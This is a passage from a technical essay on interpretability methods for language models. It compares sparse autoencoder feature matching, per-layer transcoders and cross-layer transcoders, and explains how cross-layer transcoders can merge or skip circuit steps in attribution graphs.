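Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a *flow graph*, which traces a latent back through its most similar predecessors. One graph starts from a particle physics latent at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 7, the graph includes a latent with a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 to a previous-layer latent about dark matter. At layer 17, it includes a latent with a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP latent and 0.48 to a previous-layer latent. Laptev and colleagues label both as processed. But in their steering experiments, they end a graph wherever similarity to the previous stream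 falls below 0.5, and by that standard both latents would be newborn. The thresholds vary between layers, so the label depends heavily on how researchers set them.

They also sorted latents by which of their matched predecessors were active on the same token. On Gemma, the largest group was "From nowhere", which contains latents with no active predecessor. They say this may reflect sporadic activation or a matching error. The same latent could fall into different groups on different tokens. We would expect this if the layer of origin varied with context, but imperfect matching would have the same effect.

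### What a missing match can mean

Estimates of how many features are new also depend on the matching criterion. Laptev and colleagues found that the share of latents with only an MLP predecessor falls after layer 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, and they suggest that later layers form fewer new features. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues seem to find the opposite in GPT-2 small. They counted two latents as a match only if their activations over 10 million tokens had a correlation of at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80 per cent in the later layers.

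A threshold of 0.95 is strict. Suppose a feature persists unchanged, but the SAEs at two neighbouring layers each measure it with an independent error whose variance is 10 per cent of the feature's variance. The correlation between the two latents is then $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, so the criterion counts the feature as disappearing at one layer and a new feature as appearing at the next.

The SAE may also have failed to learn a feature that is present, since even SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. These SAEs were trained at the same place in the model, so computation between layers can't explain why the other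 70 per cent were unmatched. The figure would differ for other SAEs, and those trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable. Before attributing missing matches to new computation, one could train a second SAE at the same layer and count how many latents in the first have no match in the second.

When a latent disappeared from one layer to the next, Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's dictionary had missed the feature. They projected that layer's reconstruction error onto the latent's direction and found no evidence of the feature there. They suggest that such features may have split or merged with others. The result is some evidence against dictionary failure, but only for latents that disappear. Testing the "new" label would require checking the *previous* layer's error. The projection would also miss a feature that had changed direction.

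In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), Droste, Adriano and colleagues tested cosine matching with interventions. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M and on the output of layer 8's MLP. They looked for triples in which a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the MLP output together predict a latent in the later stream. For each triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the later latent. The effect was at least two standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88 per cent of these, neither the earlier latent nor the MLP latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. With a threshold of 0.4, the figure was still 62 per cent.

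In a preliminary check on Gemma-3-4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the corresponding figures were 54 and 19 per cent. Cosine matching did considerably better in this check, and Droste and colleagues leave open whether model size, layer or SAE design explains the difference.

These percentages count triples, so they don't give the share of latents that Laptev and colleagues' rule would mislabel. A later latent can belong to many triples and may have a close match outside all of them. The intervention subtracts a known vector from the stream after layer 8 and encodes the result again, with no network computation in between. Apart from the sparsity rule, the later latent therefore changes by the MLP latent's activation times the dot product of the MLP latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. When the effect is strong but the cosine similarity is low, the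 later latent's encoder responds to a direction that its decoder doesn't resemble. Comparing decoders with encoders, as Dunefsky and colleagues do for transcoders, might recover many of these links without any intervention.

In a smaller experiment that does involve the network's computation, Droste and colleagues removed latents from the earlier stream and measured the effect on latents in the MLP output. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 92 per cent showed an effect of at least two standard deviations. The MLP's output therefore often depends on features already in the stream, even where no earlier latent resembles the result.

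Combining several measurements narrows down why a match is missing. In the idealised cases below, the probe predicts the later latent's activity from the previous layer's residual stream.

| What happened | Decoder similarity | Activation correlation | Probe at previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature persisted and both SAEs learned it | high | high | succeeds |
| The feature persisted but the earlier SAE missed it | low | low | succeeds |
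| The layer rotated the feature | low | high | succeeds |
| The layer computed it from features that fire more widely | low | low | does poorly |
| The layer computed it from a feature that fires on the same tokens | low | high | succeeds |

The probe distinguishes a dictionary failure from new computation in the second and fourth rows, although a precursor can let the probe do better than chance. A feature that attention has copied from another token would also look like the fourth row. Rotation and the last kind of multi-step circuit give identical results in every column. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find inputs where the earlier feature occurs without the later one, or intervene on the earlier feature and check whether the later one still has the same meaning.

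## What shared latents do to circuit graphs

When each layer has its own dictionary, researchers have to work out which latents at different layers represent the same feature. Any duplicates they don't merge appear as extra nodes in the circuit graph. Shared latents remove these duplicates, which is the main practical reason to use them, but they also remove some information about what each layer did.

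### Fewer nodes and shorter routes

Lindsey and colleagues explain the gain with a hypothetical circuit. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three features are still present at layer $L+4$. With a separate SAE at each of the five layers from $L$ to $L+4$, features 1 and 2 need five latents each and feature 3 needs three, so the graph has 13 nodes. Ten of its 14 arrows only connect a feature to itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have one latent per feature, so the graph would have three nodes and two arrows.

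The smaller graph is much easier to read, but it no longer shows that two MLPs helped produce feature 3. It would have the same three nodes and two arrows if layer $L+3$ only amplified what layer $L+2$ had written.

Shared latents also make causes quicker to trace. Suppose a latent that reads from layer 10 is activated mostly by another latent, which reads from layer 1 and has decoder vectors for every later layer. With separate SAEs, a researcher would have to trace the earlier feature back through a copy at every layer in between. With a crosscoder, the researcher can attribute the effect directly to the activation at layer 1. The circuit may then have far fewer steps than the network has layers.

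The hop is correct if the network carried the feature from layer 1 to layer 10. If the network erased the feature at layer 4 and computed it again at layer 7, the crosscoder would still attribute it to layer 1, because the latent has only one activation. When Lindsey and colleagues proposed this approach, they warned that the crosscoder's causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model.

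The count of 13 applies to SAEs on the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) predict only what each MLP adds, so they need no latent at layers that merely carry a feature. If one MLP writes feature 1 and another writes feature 2, a PLT graph of the same circuit has four latents, two of them for feature 3. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) therefore saves nodes compared with PLTs mainly for features that several MLPs write, and these are the features whose layer of origin is hardest to determine.

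### From a CLT to an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* describes how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs by extending the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues to latents that write to several layers. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They then replace every MLP with the CLT, hold the recorded values fixed, and add a term at each layer and token to correct the CLT's error. This *local replacement model* has exactly the same activations as the original model on that prompt.

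The latents' thresholds are now the only nonlinear steps. The value that a latent compares with its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which can be token embeddings, active latents or *error nodes* (the corrections). Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For an edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$, the weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} \big(d_s^{\,l}\big)^{\top} J^{\,l\to t}\, e_t .$$

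Here $f_s$ is the source's activation, and $l_s$ and $l_t$ are the layers where the two latents read the residual stream. The vector $d_s^{\,l}$ is the source's decoder vector for the MLP output at layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\,l\to t}$ describes how a vector written at layer $l$ reaches the target through the residual connection and the frozen attention heads, but not through other MLPs. If both latents are at the same token and we ignore attention and normalisation, $J$ is the identity and each term is the same dot product as for ordinary transcoders.

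For a PLT latent, the sum has a single term, because the latent writes only at its own layer. For a CLT latent, the sum has one term for each layer from the source through the layer before the target.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that this method gives exact edge weights, whereas earlier methods removed latents one at a time or used rougher gradient estimates. But the weights are exact for the replacement model, and the network itself may not take the same steps.

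Freezing attention also leaves a gap in both CLT and PLT graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is probably why attention went to the earlier "Sally".

### What the sum over layers leaves out

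The sum of the terms doesn't show which write mattered. For example, a source latent might read layer 5 with activation 2, and a target might read layer 9. The numbers below are invented dot products, one for each layer the source writes to.

| Case | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Sum | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early write | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mostly a late write | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
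| Written, erased, rewritten | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In each case the graph contains one edge of weight 3 from a node at layer 5. But deleting the latent's write at layer 8 would remove none of this input to the target in the first case, 80 per cent of it in the second and all of it in the third. If the target is at a different token, the sum also combines different routes, since a write at layer 5 can pass through attention heads at more layers than a write at layer 8.

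The separate terms exist before the addition, so an analysis could keep them. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) keep a similar breakdown for the image model CLIP. For every pair of layers, they calculate how much of the predicted MLP output at the later layer comes from latents that read the earlier one. At tokens that represent image patches, each layer's output comes mainly from latents at the same layer, but at the token that summarises the whole image, it comes from many earlier layers.

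Splitting an edge in this way identifies the MLP whose output the latent helps to predict, but not what caused that output. For example, the MLP at layer 8 reads the residual stream at that layer, which may include features that didn't exist at layer 5, while the CLT's prediction uses the activation it computed at layer 5.

### Path length, completeness and replacement

To compare graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is the corresponding entry of

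$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A^n$ covers the paths with $n$ edges. The average path length is the typical number of edges between the token embeddings and the output, with stronger paths counting for more.

Two other measures concern the error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of nodes' direct input that comes from latents and embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output strongly. The *replacement score* is stricter. It is the share of the output's total influence that goes all the way back to the token embeddings without ending at an error node. These are the figures for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in each kind of dictionary:

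| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Ameisen and colleagues list these numbers beside graphs of individual prompts, so the numbers may describe those examples rather than averages over all 260 test prompts. Across the test set, they found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than anything else they tried.

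Completeness is almost equal for the CLT and the PLTs, but their replacement scores are far apart, mostly because paths are longer in the PLT graphs. The replacement score is the probability that a path traced backwards from the output ends at an embedding, when each incoming edge is chosen with a probability equal to its rescaled weight. If every node receives a share $c$ of its input from latents and embeddings, a path with $n$ edges avoids all error nodes with probability $c^n$. This gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs. If the PLT paths were as short as the CLT paths, the PLT figure would be 0.56.

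The close match with the reported scores is probably partly luck, because real paths vary in length and the path lengths and scores may come from different prompts. But the calculation shows why a high replacement score is weak evidence that a CLT has merged only duplicates. Removing a node shortens the path and raises the score whether the node was a duplicate or a real intermediate step.

### Seven Copenhagen latents

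The merging is visible in the graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". In the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, all of these latents collapse into latents at layer 1.

They connect such chains with the growth of the residual stream, since a network has to keep amplifying an early feature for later layers to use it. PLTs need a separate latent for each MLP that amplifies the feature, whereas one CLT latent can account for all of that amplification.

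A long chain is also easily broken. If the PLT at one layer has not learned a Copenhagen latent, the path ends there at an error node, and nothing connects the later latents to the word in the prompt. For example, if each of seven PLTs independently has a 90 per cent chance of having learned its latent, the chain is intact only 48 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues call this *chain-breaking*, and collapsing the chain reduces the risk of it.

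However, in the PLT graph, a set of Copenhagen latents activates a Denmark latent, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark latents at successive layers reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful to the network's mechanism to the extent that the network itself works this way. They don't claim to have established that the network does, since the PLTs also only approximate it.

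A CLT can miss such an interaction and still fit its training data perfectly. Suppose layer 1 writes "Copenhagen" with strength 1, layer 6 uses it to write "Denmark" with strength 1, and layer 9 adds another unit of "Copenhagen", half in response to "Copenhagen" and half in response to "Denmark". If the two features always occur together in the training text, a single latent that reads layer 1 can predict both "Copenhagen" writes exactly. But if something removes "Denmark" after layer 6, the network ends up with 1.5 units of "Copenhagen", while the CLT still predicts 2. The same mismatch could occur on a text about the village of Copenhagen in New York State if "Denmark" stays inactive. The half-unit difference would then appear in the graph as part of an error node at layer 9.

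### Harmless and harmful merging

Merging a chain is harmless when each later copy responds only to earlier copies of the same feature. The first activation then determines the later ones, and the graph omits only which MLPs amplified the feature. If another feature affects the later copies, the graph wrongly attributes that feature's effect to the original latent. In the example above, half of the write at layer 9 is due to "Denmark", but the CLT attributes all of it to "Copenhagen" at layer 1.

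One can tell these situations apart in a PLT graph by comparing, for each later copy, the edges from earlier copies with the edges from latents for other features. If a Copenhagen latent at layer 9 receives 95 per cent of its input from earlier Copenhagen latents, merging it with them loses little, but if it receives half from Denmark latents, it should stay separate.

The same comparison bears on whether layers amplified a feature or constructed it jointly, which Lindsey and colleagues hoped circuit analysis would settle. A CLT graph is poorly suited to this because one latent may already cover all the layers involved. A PLT graph should show amplification as a strong edge from the first layer's latent to the second's, and joint construction as both latents receiving their input from the same earlier features.

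PLT edges can be wrong too. If a feature and its causes nearly always occur together, a transcoder can read the wrong one and still predict the MLP's output well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests something close to this by measuring the cosine similarity between the transcoder's and the real MLP's responses to small changes in input, where 1 means the responses match up to scale. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler replacement that kept a sparse set of the MLP's own neurons. So although a PLT graph preserves distinctions between layers that a CLT graph may remove, those distinctions still need testing on the network.

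| Question | Most suitable graph |
|---|---|
| Which words and concepts in the prompt led to the output? | CLT |
| Which MLPs write this feature? | PLT, or CLT with each edge split by layer |
| Did a later layer amplify the feature or help to construct it? | PLT, then an intervention |
| Does another feature help to maintain this one? | PLT, then an intervention |
| Why did an attention head attend to a particular token? | neither, unless the graph also explains attention |

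For the first question, a CLT's shorter paths are an advantage even if they leave out some steps. Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a researcher who can't follow a graph back to the prompt learns little from its extra detail.

### What later work uses

Circuit-tracing work since March 2025 has used both per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Researchers have chosen between them more for ease of training, compactness and accuracy than for locating computations. The circuit-tracer library began with PLTs, including an existing set for Gemma 2 2B, and added CLTs later. Hanna and colleagues say that CLTs give sparser circuits but are harder to train.

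CLTs take more compute to train than PLTs because they have more decoders. Barez and colleagues explain that a CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs needs $L$. For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, that is 351 against 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for this model would take about 210 hours on one H100, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others.

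Researchers from five organisations compared the designs again on GPT-2, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". They also tried PLTs with an added linear connection from each MLP's input to its output, hoping to capture cross-layer features more efficiently. This lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 without improving the replacement score.

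Their collaboration also produced a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It contains a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". In a CLT graph, such a shortcut could be a real direct route, or it could appear because a latent absorbed the intermediate step.

Some later projects kept CLTs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) chose them to remove duplicate nodes and built software to make training them practical. Their CLTs reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training the Llama CLT took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

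The largest reported advantage for CLTs comes from a small protein model. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of the six-layer ESM2 model and tested how well its final MLP output identified protein families. The average F1 score was 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with the CLT and 0.50 with PLTs. The rank correlations for predicting how well mutated proteins function were much closer, at 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for the PLTs. The two designs had the same sparsity, but the CLT had 21 decoder matrices and the PLTs had six. The CLT could also use latents from every layer to predict the final MLP output, which helps accuracy but doesn't require the CLT to preserve the order of the network's steps.

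Other work trains a separate transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this to trace circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. To address the gap left by frozen attention, the research group OpenMOSS has combined MLP transcoders with interpretable attention units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and circuits, offers the resulting graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, and they include information about why attention went to particular tokens.

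In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used CLTs to study how GPT-2 completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The CLTs recovered interpretable structure, but it differed in some respects from the mechanism that earlier researchers had found without them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

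## How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT latent can merge duplicates of one feature, but it can also skip a step in which the network computed a different feature. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows its true circuits. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) therefore started with a small network whose circuit they had designed, then looked for signs of the same problem in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

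### A circuit with a known middle step

The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Neuron $e$ is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ is 1 in the opposite case. Their sum is therefore 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they agree. In the same way, $g+h$ shows whether $c$ and $d$ differ. Layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines the two results:

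$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Here is one input that makes the whole expression true and one that makes it false:

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $e+f+g+h-1$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Layer 1 computes $i$, because its neuron is the only component that writes $i$. That neuron reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. If we delete those four values before layer 1 reads them, $i$ is 0 on every input.

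Lange and colleagues suggest a simple sign of a multi-step circuit like this one. They argue that if an earlier layer writes in a direction largely at right angles to what the later layer writes, the earlier layer must have computed a distinct intermediate feature. This test works here, where every value has its own dimension, but it gives weaker evidence in a language model. Results from Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder on a single MLP suggest that MLPs pass many features along on a different axis. An MLP that does this could also write at right angles to the original feature without computing anything new.

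### What the transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs, each with 32 latents per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT's layer-0 latents read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and can help predict the outputs of both MLPs. Its layer-1 latents read the stream after layer 0, which also contains $e$ to $h$, and help predict only the output of layer 1.

The PLTs reproduced the designed circuit. At layer 1, the encoder had nonzero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its latents fired only on the four inputs for which the expression is true. The CLT also reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, its layer-1 latents never fired. It predicted $i$ entirely from layer-0 latents, about two of which were active per input on average.

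Only eight of the 32 layer-0 latents ever fired, and together they work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four true inputs, and each sets the outputs of both layers for its input. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the unwanted contributions.

A shortcut of this kind is easy to build by hand. Consider the latent

$$t_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3).$$

The sum $a-b+c-d$ is 4 if $a$ and $c$ are true while $b$ and $d$ are false, and at most 2 otherwise. So $t_1$ is 1 on that one input and 0 on the other 15. Changing the signs gives three more latents, one for each of the other inputs where $i$ is true. If each of the four has a decoder vector of length 1 for layer 1's output, they reproduce $i$ exactly. Another four latents at layer 0 can copy $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

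The sparsity penalty does not favor the real circuit over this shortcut. Both solutions need the copies of $e$ to $h$, of which one is active on average. The real circuit also uses one layer-1 latent that is active on a quarter of the inputs, while the shortcut uses four latents that are each active on a sixteenth. Both average 1.25 active latents per input, all with activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. The shortcut needs eight latents instead of five, but the penalty depends only on the active ones.

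The experiment made a lookup table easy to learn because each layer had twice as many latents as there were inputs. The table grows quickly with more inputs. For an AND of $n$ XORs, the two-step circuit needs $2n+1$ neurons, while the table needs $2^n$ latents for the true cases. With ten XORs, the circuit needs 21 neurons and the table needs 1,024 latents. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in higher dimensions, in which case a CLT would have to represent the intermediate steps. But a large CLT has millions of latents, so a table that covers only the common combinations could still fit.

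The PLTs could also have skipped the middle step, though they didn't in this experiment. Because $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ persist in the residual stream, a PLT at layer 1 could have read them directly and used the same four latents $t_1$ to $t_4$, again at no extra penalty. Its graph would then have shown the wrong causes for $i$, but it would still have correctly shown that layer 1 writes $i$.

### Why the encoder layer is not the layer of computation

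The network computes $i$ at layer 1, from values that don't exist until layer 0 has finished. In the CLT's graph, though, the latents that produce $i$ are at layer 0. They read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ before the first MLP and compute $i$ directly from them.

A CLT latent's encoder layer is a layer from which one weighted sum and one threshold are enough to predict some later MLP outputs, at least on the training inputs. The network itself may need several more layers to reach the same result. This also limits what we can conclude from the layers that a crosscoder's encoder reads. If a latent depends only on layer 12, the network may have computed the feature by that layer, or the latent's own threshold may have completed the computation. A linear probe with no threshold would help distinguish these cases, since no linear function of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ equals $i$ on all 16 inputs.

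The decoder vectors are more informative, because they show which MLP outputs a latent helps to predict. In the hand-built shortcut, $t_1$ has a decoder vector only for layer 1, which writes $i$. In the trained CLT, the latents for the true inputs write to both layers, since they also set $e$ to $h$. We would see the same profile if the two MLPs had built a single feature together from the same inputs. As Lange and colleagues point out, the CLT makes the circuit look like cross-layer superposition, even though layer 1 depends completely on layer 0.

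Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that training a CLT to reconstruct every layer's MLP output, instead of only the model's final output, would keep its mechanisms close to the network's. In the toy model, the CLT reconstructs every layer's output exactly but still omits a step. It can do this because matching every layer's output does not require deriving each output from the previous one.

### Why extra decoder vectors cost so little

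The two solutions tie in the toy model, but a CLT's usual sparsity penalty often favours the shortcut. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining a latent's decoder vectors, so ten decoder vectors of length 1 count as $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ if they belong to one latent but as 10 if they belong to ten separate latents.

The saving is even larger for short decoder vectors. If a latent's joined decoder has length $R$, adding a vector of length $r$ at another layer raises the penalty, for an activation of 1, by

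$$\sqrt{R^2 + r^2} - R \;\approx\; \frac{r^2}{2R}$$

when $r$ is small. A new latent with a single decoder vector of length $r$ would add $r$. For $R = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, extending the existing latent adds about 0.02 and using a new latent adds 0.2. An early latent that is already active can therefore make many small contributions to later layers at almost no cost.

To see when this would remove a step, suppose a feature A is present with strength 1 on some set of tokens. On a proportion $q$ of those tokens, a later MLP uses A to write a different feature B, also with strength 1. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each. It reconstructs everything, and its average penalty is $\lambda(1+q)$. The alternative is to give A's latent a second decoder vector, of length $q$ along B's direction. This leaves an average squared error of $q(1-q)$ but reduces the penalty to $\lambda\sqrt{1+q^2}$.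 If we ignore the way the penalty shrinks decoder vectors, the merged latent has the lower loss when

$$\lambda\left(1 + q - \sqrt{1+q^2}\right) > q(1-q).$$

For $\lambda = 0.3$, this holds when $q$ is above about 0.8. The merged latent would then predict some of B on every token with A, but the network writes no B on up to a fifth of them. If the penalty used the sum of the decoder vectors' lengths instead of the length of the joined vector, merging would not reduce the penalty, and separate latents would have the lower loss for any $q$ below 1.

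B might also depend on something besides A, as in the XOR circuit, where neither XOR is enough by itself. The CLT then can't simply extend A's latent. It needs early latents for the relevant combinations, and the number of combinations can limit how many steps the CLT can skip.

The tanh in the penalty of Ameisen and colleagues increases the advantage of long latents. Suppose $c$ and the activation are both 1, and leave out the overall factor $\lambda$. A latent with one decoder vector of length 1 then has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. Ten such latents have a total penalty of about 7.6, while one latent with ten such decoder vectors has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{10}) \approx 1.0$. Because the tanh levels off, the penalty comes close to counting active latents, regardless of how many layers each one writes to. With a TopK rule, additional decoder vectors add no penalty.

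These calculations establish that the incentive exists, but not how often it affects what a transcoder learns. If it does have an effect, active latents should shift towards the early layers, and so should the influence that attribution graphs assign to them. Lange and colleagues looked for both shifts in language models.

### Active latents across depth

For GPT-2 small, a CLT and PLTs were trained on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active. The PLTs were trained jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so that the CLT would differ mainly in its cross-layer decoders. In the PLTs, L0 was similar at every layer. In the CLT, it was often more than three times as high at layer 0 as at later layers, and especially low near the end of the model.

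The control makes it unlikely that the pattern simply reflects the activations of GPT-2 small. But a shift towards early layers doesn't imply that the CLT skipped any steps. Merging the duplicate latents of an amplified feature, which is what CLTs are for, also shifts active latents towards early layers. The L0 comparison measures the combined effect of removing duplicates and removing real steps.

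The shift also looks different in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their main design selects 360 latents per token from all layers together, so training determines how many each layer gets. They compared this with a CLT that always activates ten latents at each layer.

| Layers of Qwen3-8B-Base | Active latents per layer when training sets the number |
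|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 13.8 |
| Most of layers 10 to 22 | 12 to 14 |
| Layer 16 (the highest) | 14.4 |
| Layer 36 (the last) | 0.9 |

The number of latents per layer peaks in the middle of the model, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. From layer 5 to layer 27, it correlates at 0.85 with the share of variance that the fixed CLT fails to explain. The first layers are an exception, since they are easy to reconstruct but get almost as many latents as the middle ones. Citing Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues explain this by the fact that latents in the first layers can write to all later layers with little penalty. They give the same reason for the small number of latents in the last layers, whose outputs the CLT partly reconstructs from earlier latents.

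A CLT with JumpReLU latents, the type used for GPT-2 small, also peaked at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B-Base. CLTs therefore don't always have a strong concentration of active latents at layer 0, although both studies found few at the end of the model. Zhuo and colleagues did not train PLTs, so their results don't show how many latents each layer would need if every latent could write only to its own layer.

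The selection rule may itself favour latents with many decoder vectors. It ranks each latent by its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. At the same activation, a latent with ten decoder vectors of length 1 scores 3.2 times as high as a latent with one such vector.

The flexible CLT also had a higher average replacement score than the fixed one on 100 prompts (0.617 against 0.577), although it reconstructed the last nine layers less well. A CLT can therefore score higher even if it assigns almost no latents to the final layers.

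### Attribution in Gemma 2 2B

The other prediction concerns the influence of each layer's latents on the output. Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a CLT that Hanna and Piotrowski trained, and with PLTs from Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries released by Google DeepMind. They describe using 60 prompts, split equally between memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet, but their caption for the plot gives the number as 45.

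For each graph, they took the edges with positive weights and calculated the share that comes from latents at or below each layer. If $E_l$ is the set of such edges from latents at layer $l$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$, the cumulative share up to layer $n$ is

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n} \sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}{\sum_{l} \sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}.$$

With the PLTs, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. In a 26-layer model, steady growth would put about 8 per cent of the total in layers 0 and 1. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from those two layers.

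The measure assigns each edge to the layer its source latent reads, even though a CLT edge also includes the latent's later writes. The comparison will therefore show some concentration in early layers even for a CLT that has merged only duplicates. Splitting each edge by the layer of the decoder vector would show how much of the early contribution comes from early writes. The concentration is still surprisingly strong, because if the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B compute new features from older ones, a faithful CLT should need latents that read those layers, and their edges should contribute noticeably to the total.

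The two sets of dictionaries also came from different groups, and the PLTs may not have been equally sparse at every layer. In sjgerstner's list in *Variation of average L0 across layers*, the sparsest available transcoders have 49 to 95 active latents in each of layers 0 to 10, but only 5 to 41 in later layers. If Lange and colleagues used these versions, the PLTs had more active latents in early layers. That would probably raise the PLTs' early share, so it can't easily explain why the CLT's share was so much higher. Training both designs on the same data with the same sparsity, as Lange and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, would be a cleaner test.

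### Two accounts of the MIT licence

Shifts in L0 and attribution don't show which steps are missing. Lange and colleagues studied a concrete case, how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT licence, a standard software licence found in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. The verb-list group gets its input from the verbs in the text and from latents for software and legal contexts. The "sell" group depends on latents that detect "and/or" and the licence context, and also has direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence. Lange and colleagues interpret this as ordinary grammar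 with a small memorised correction.

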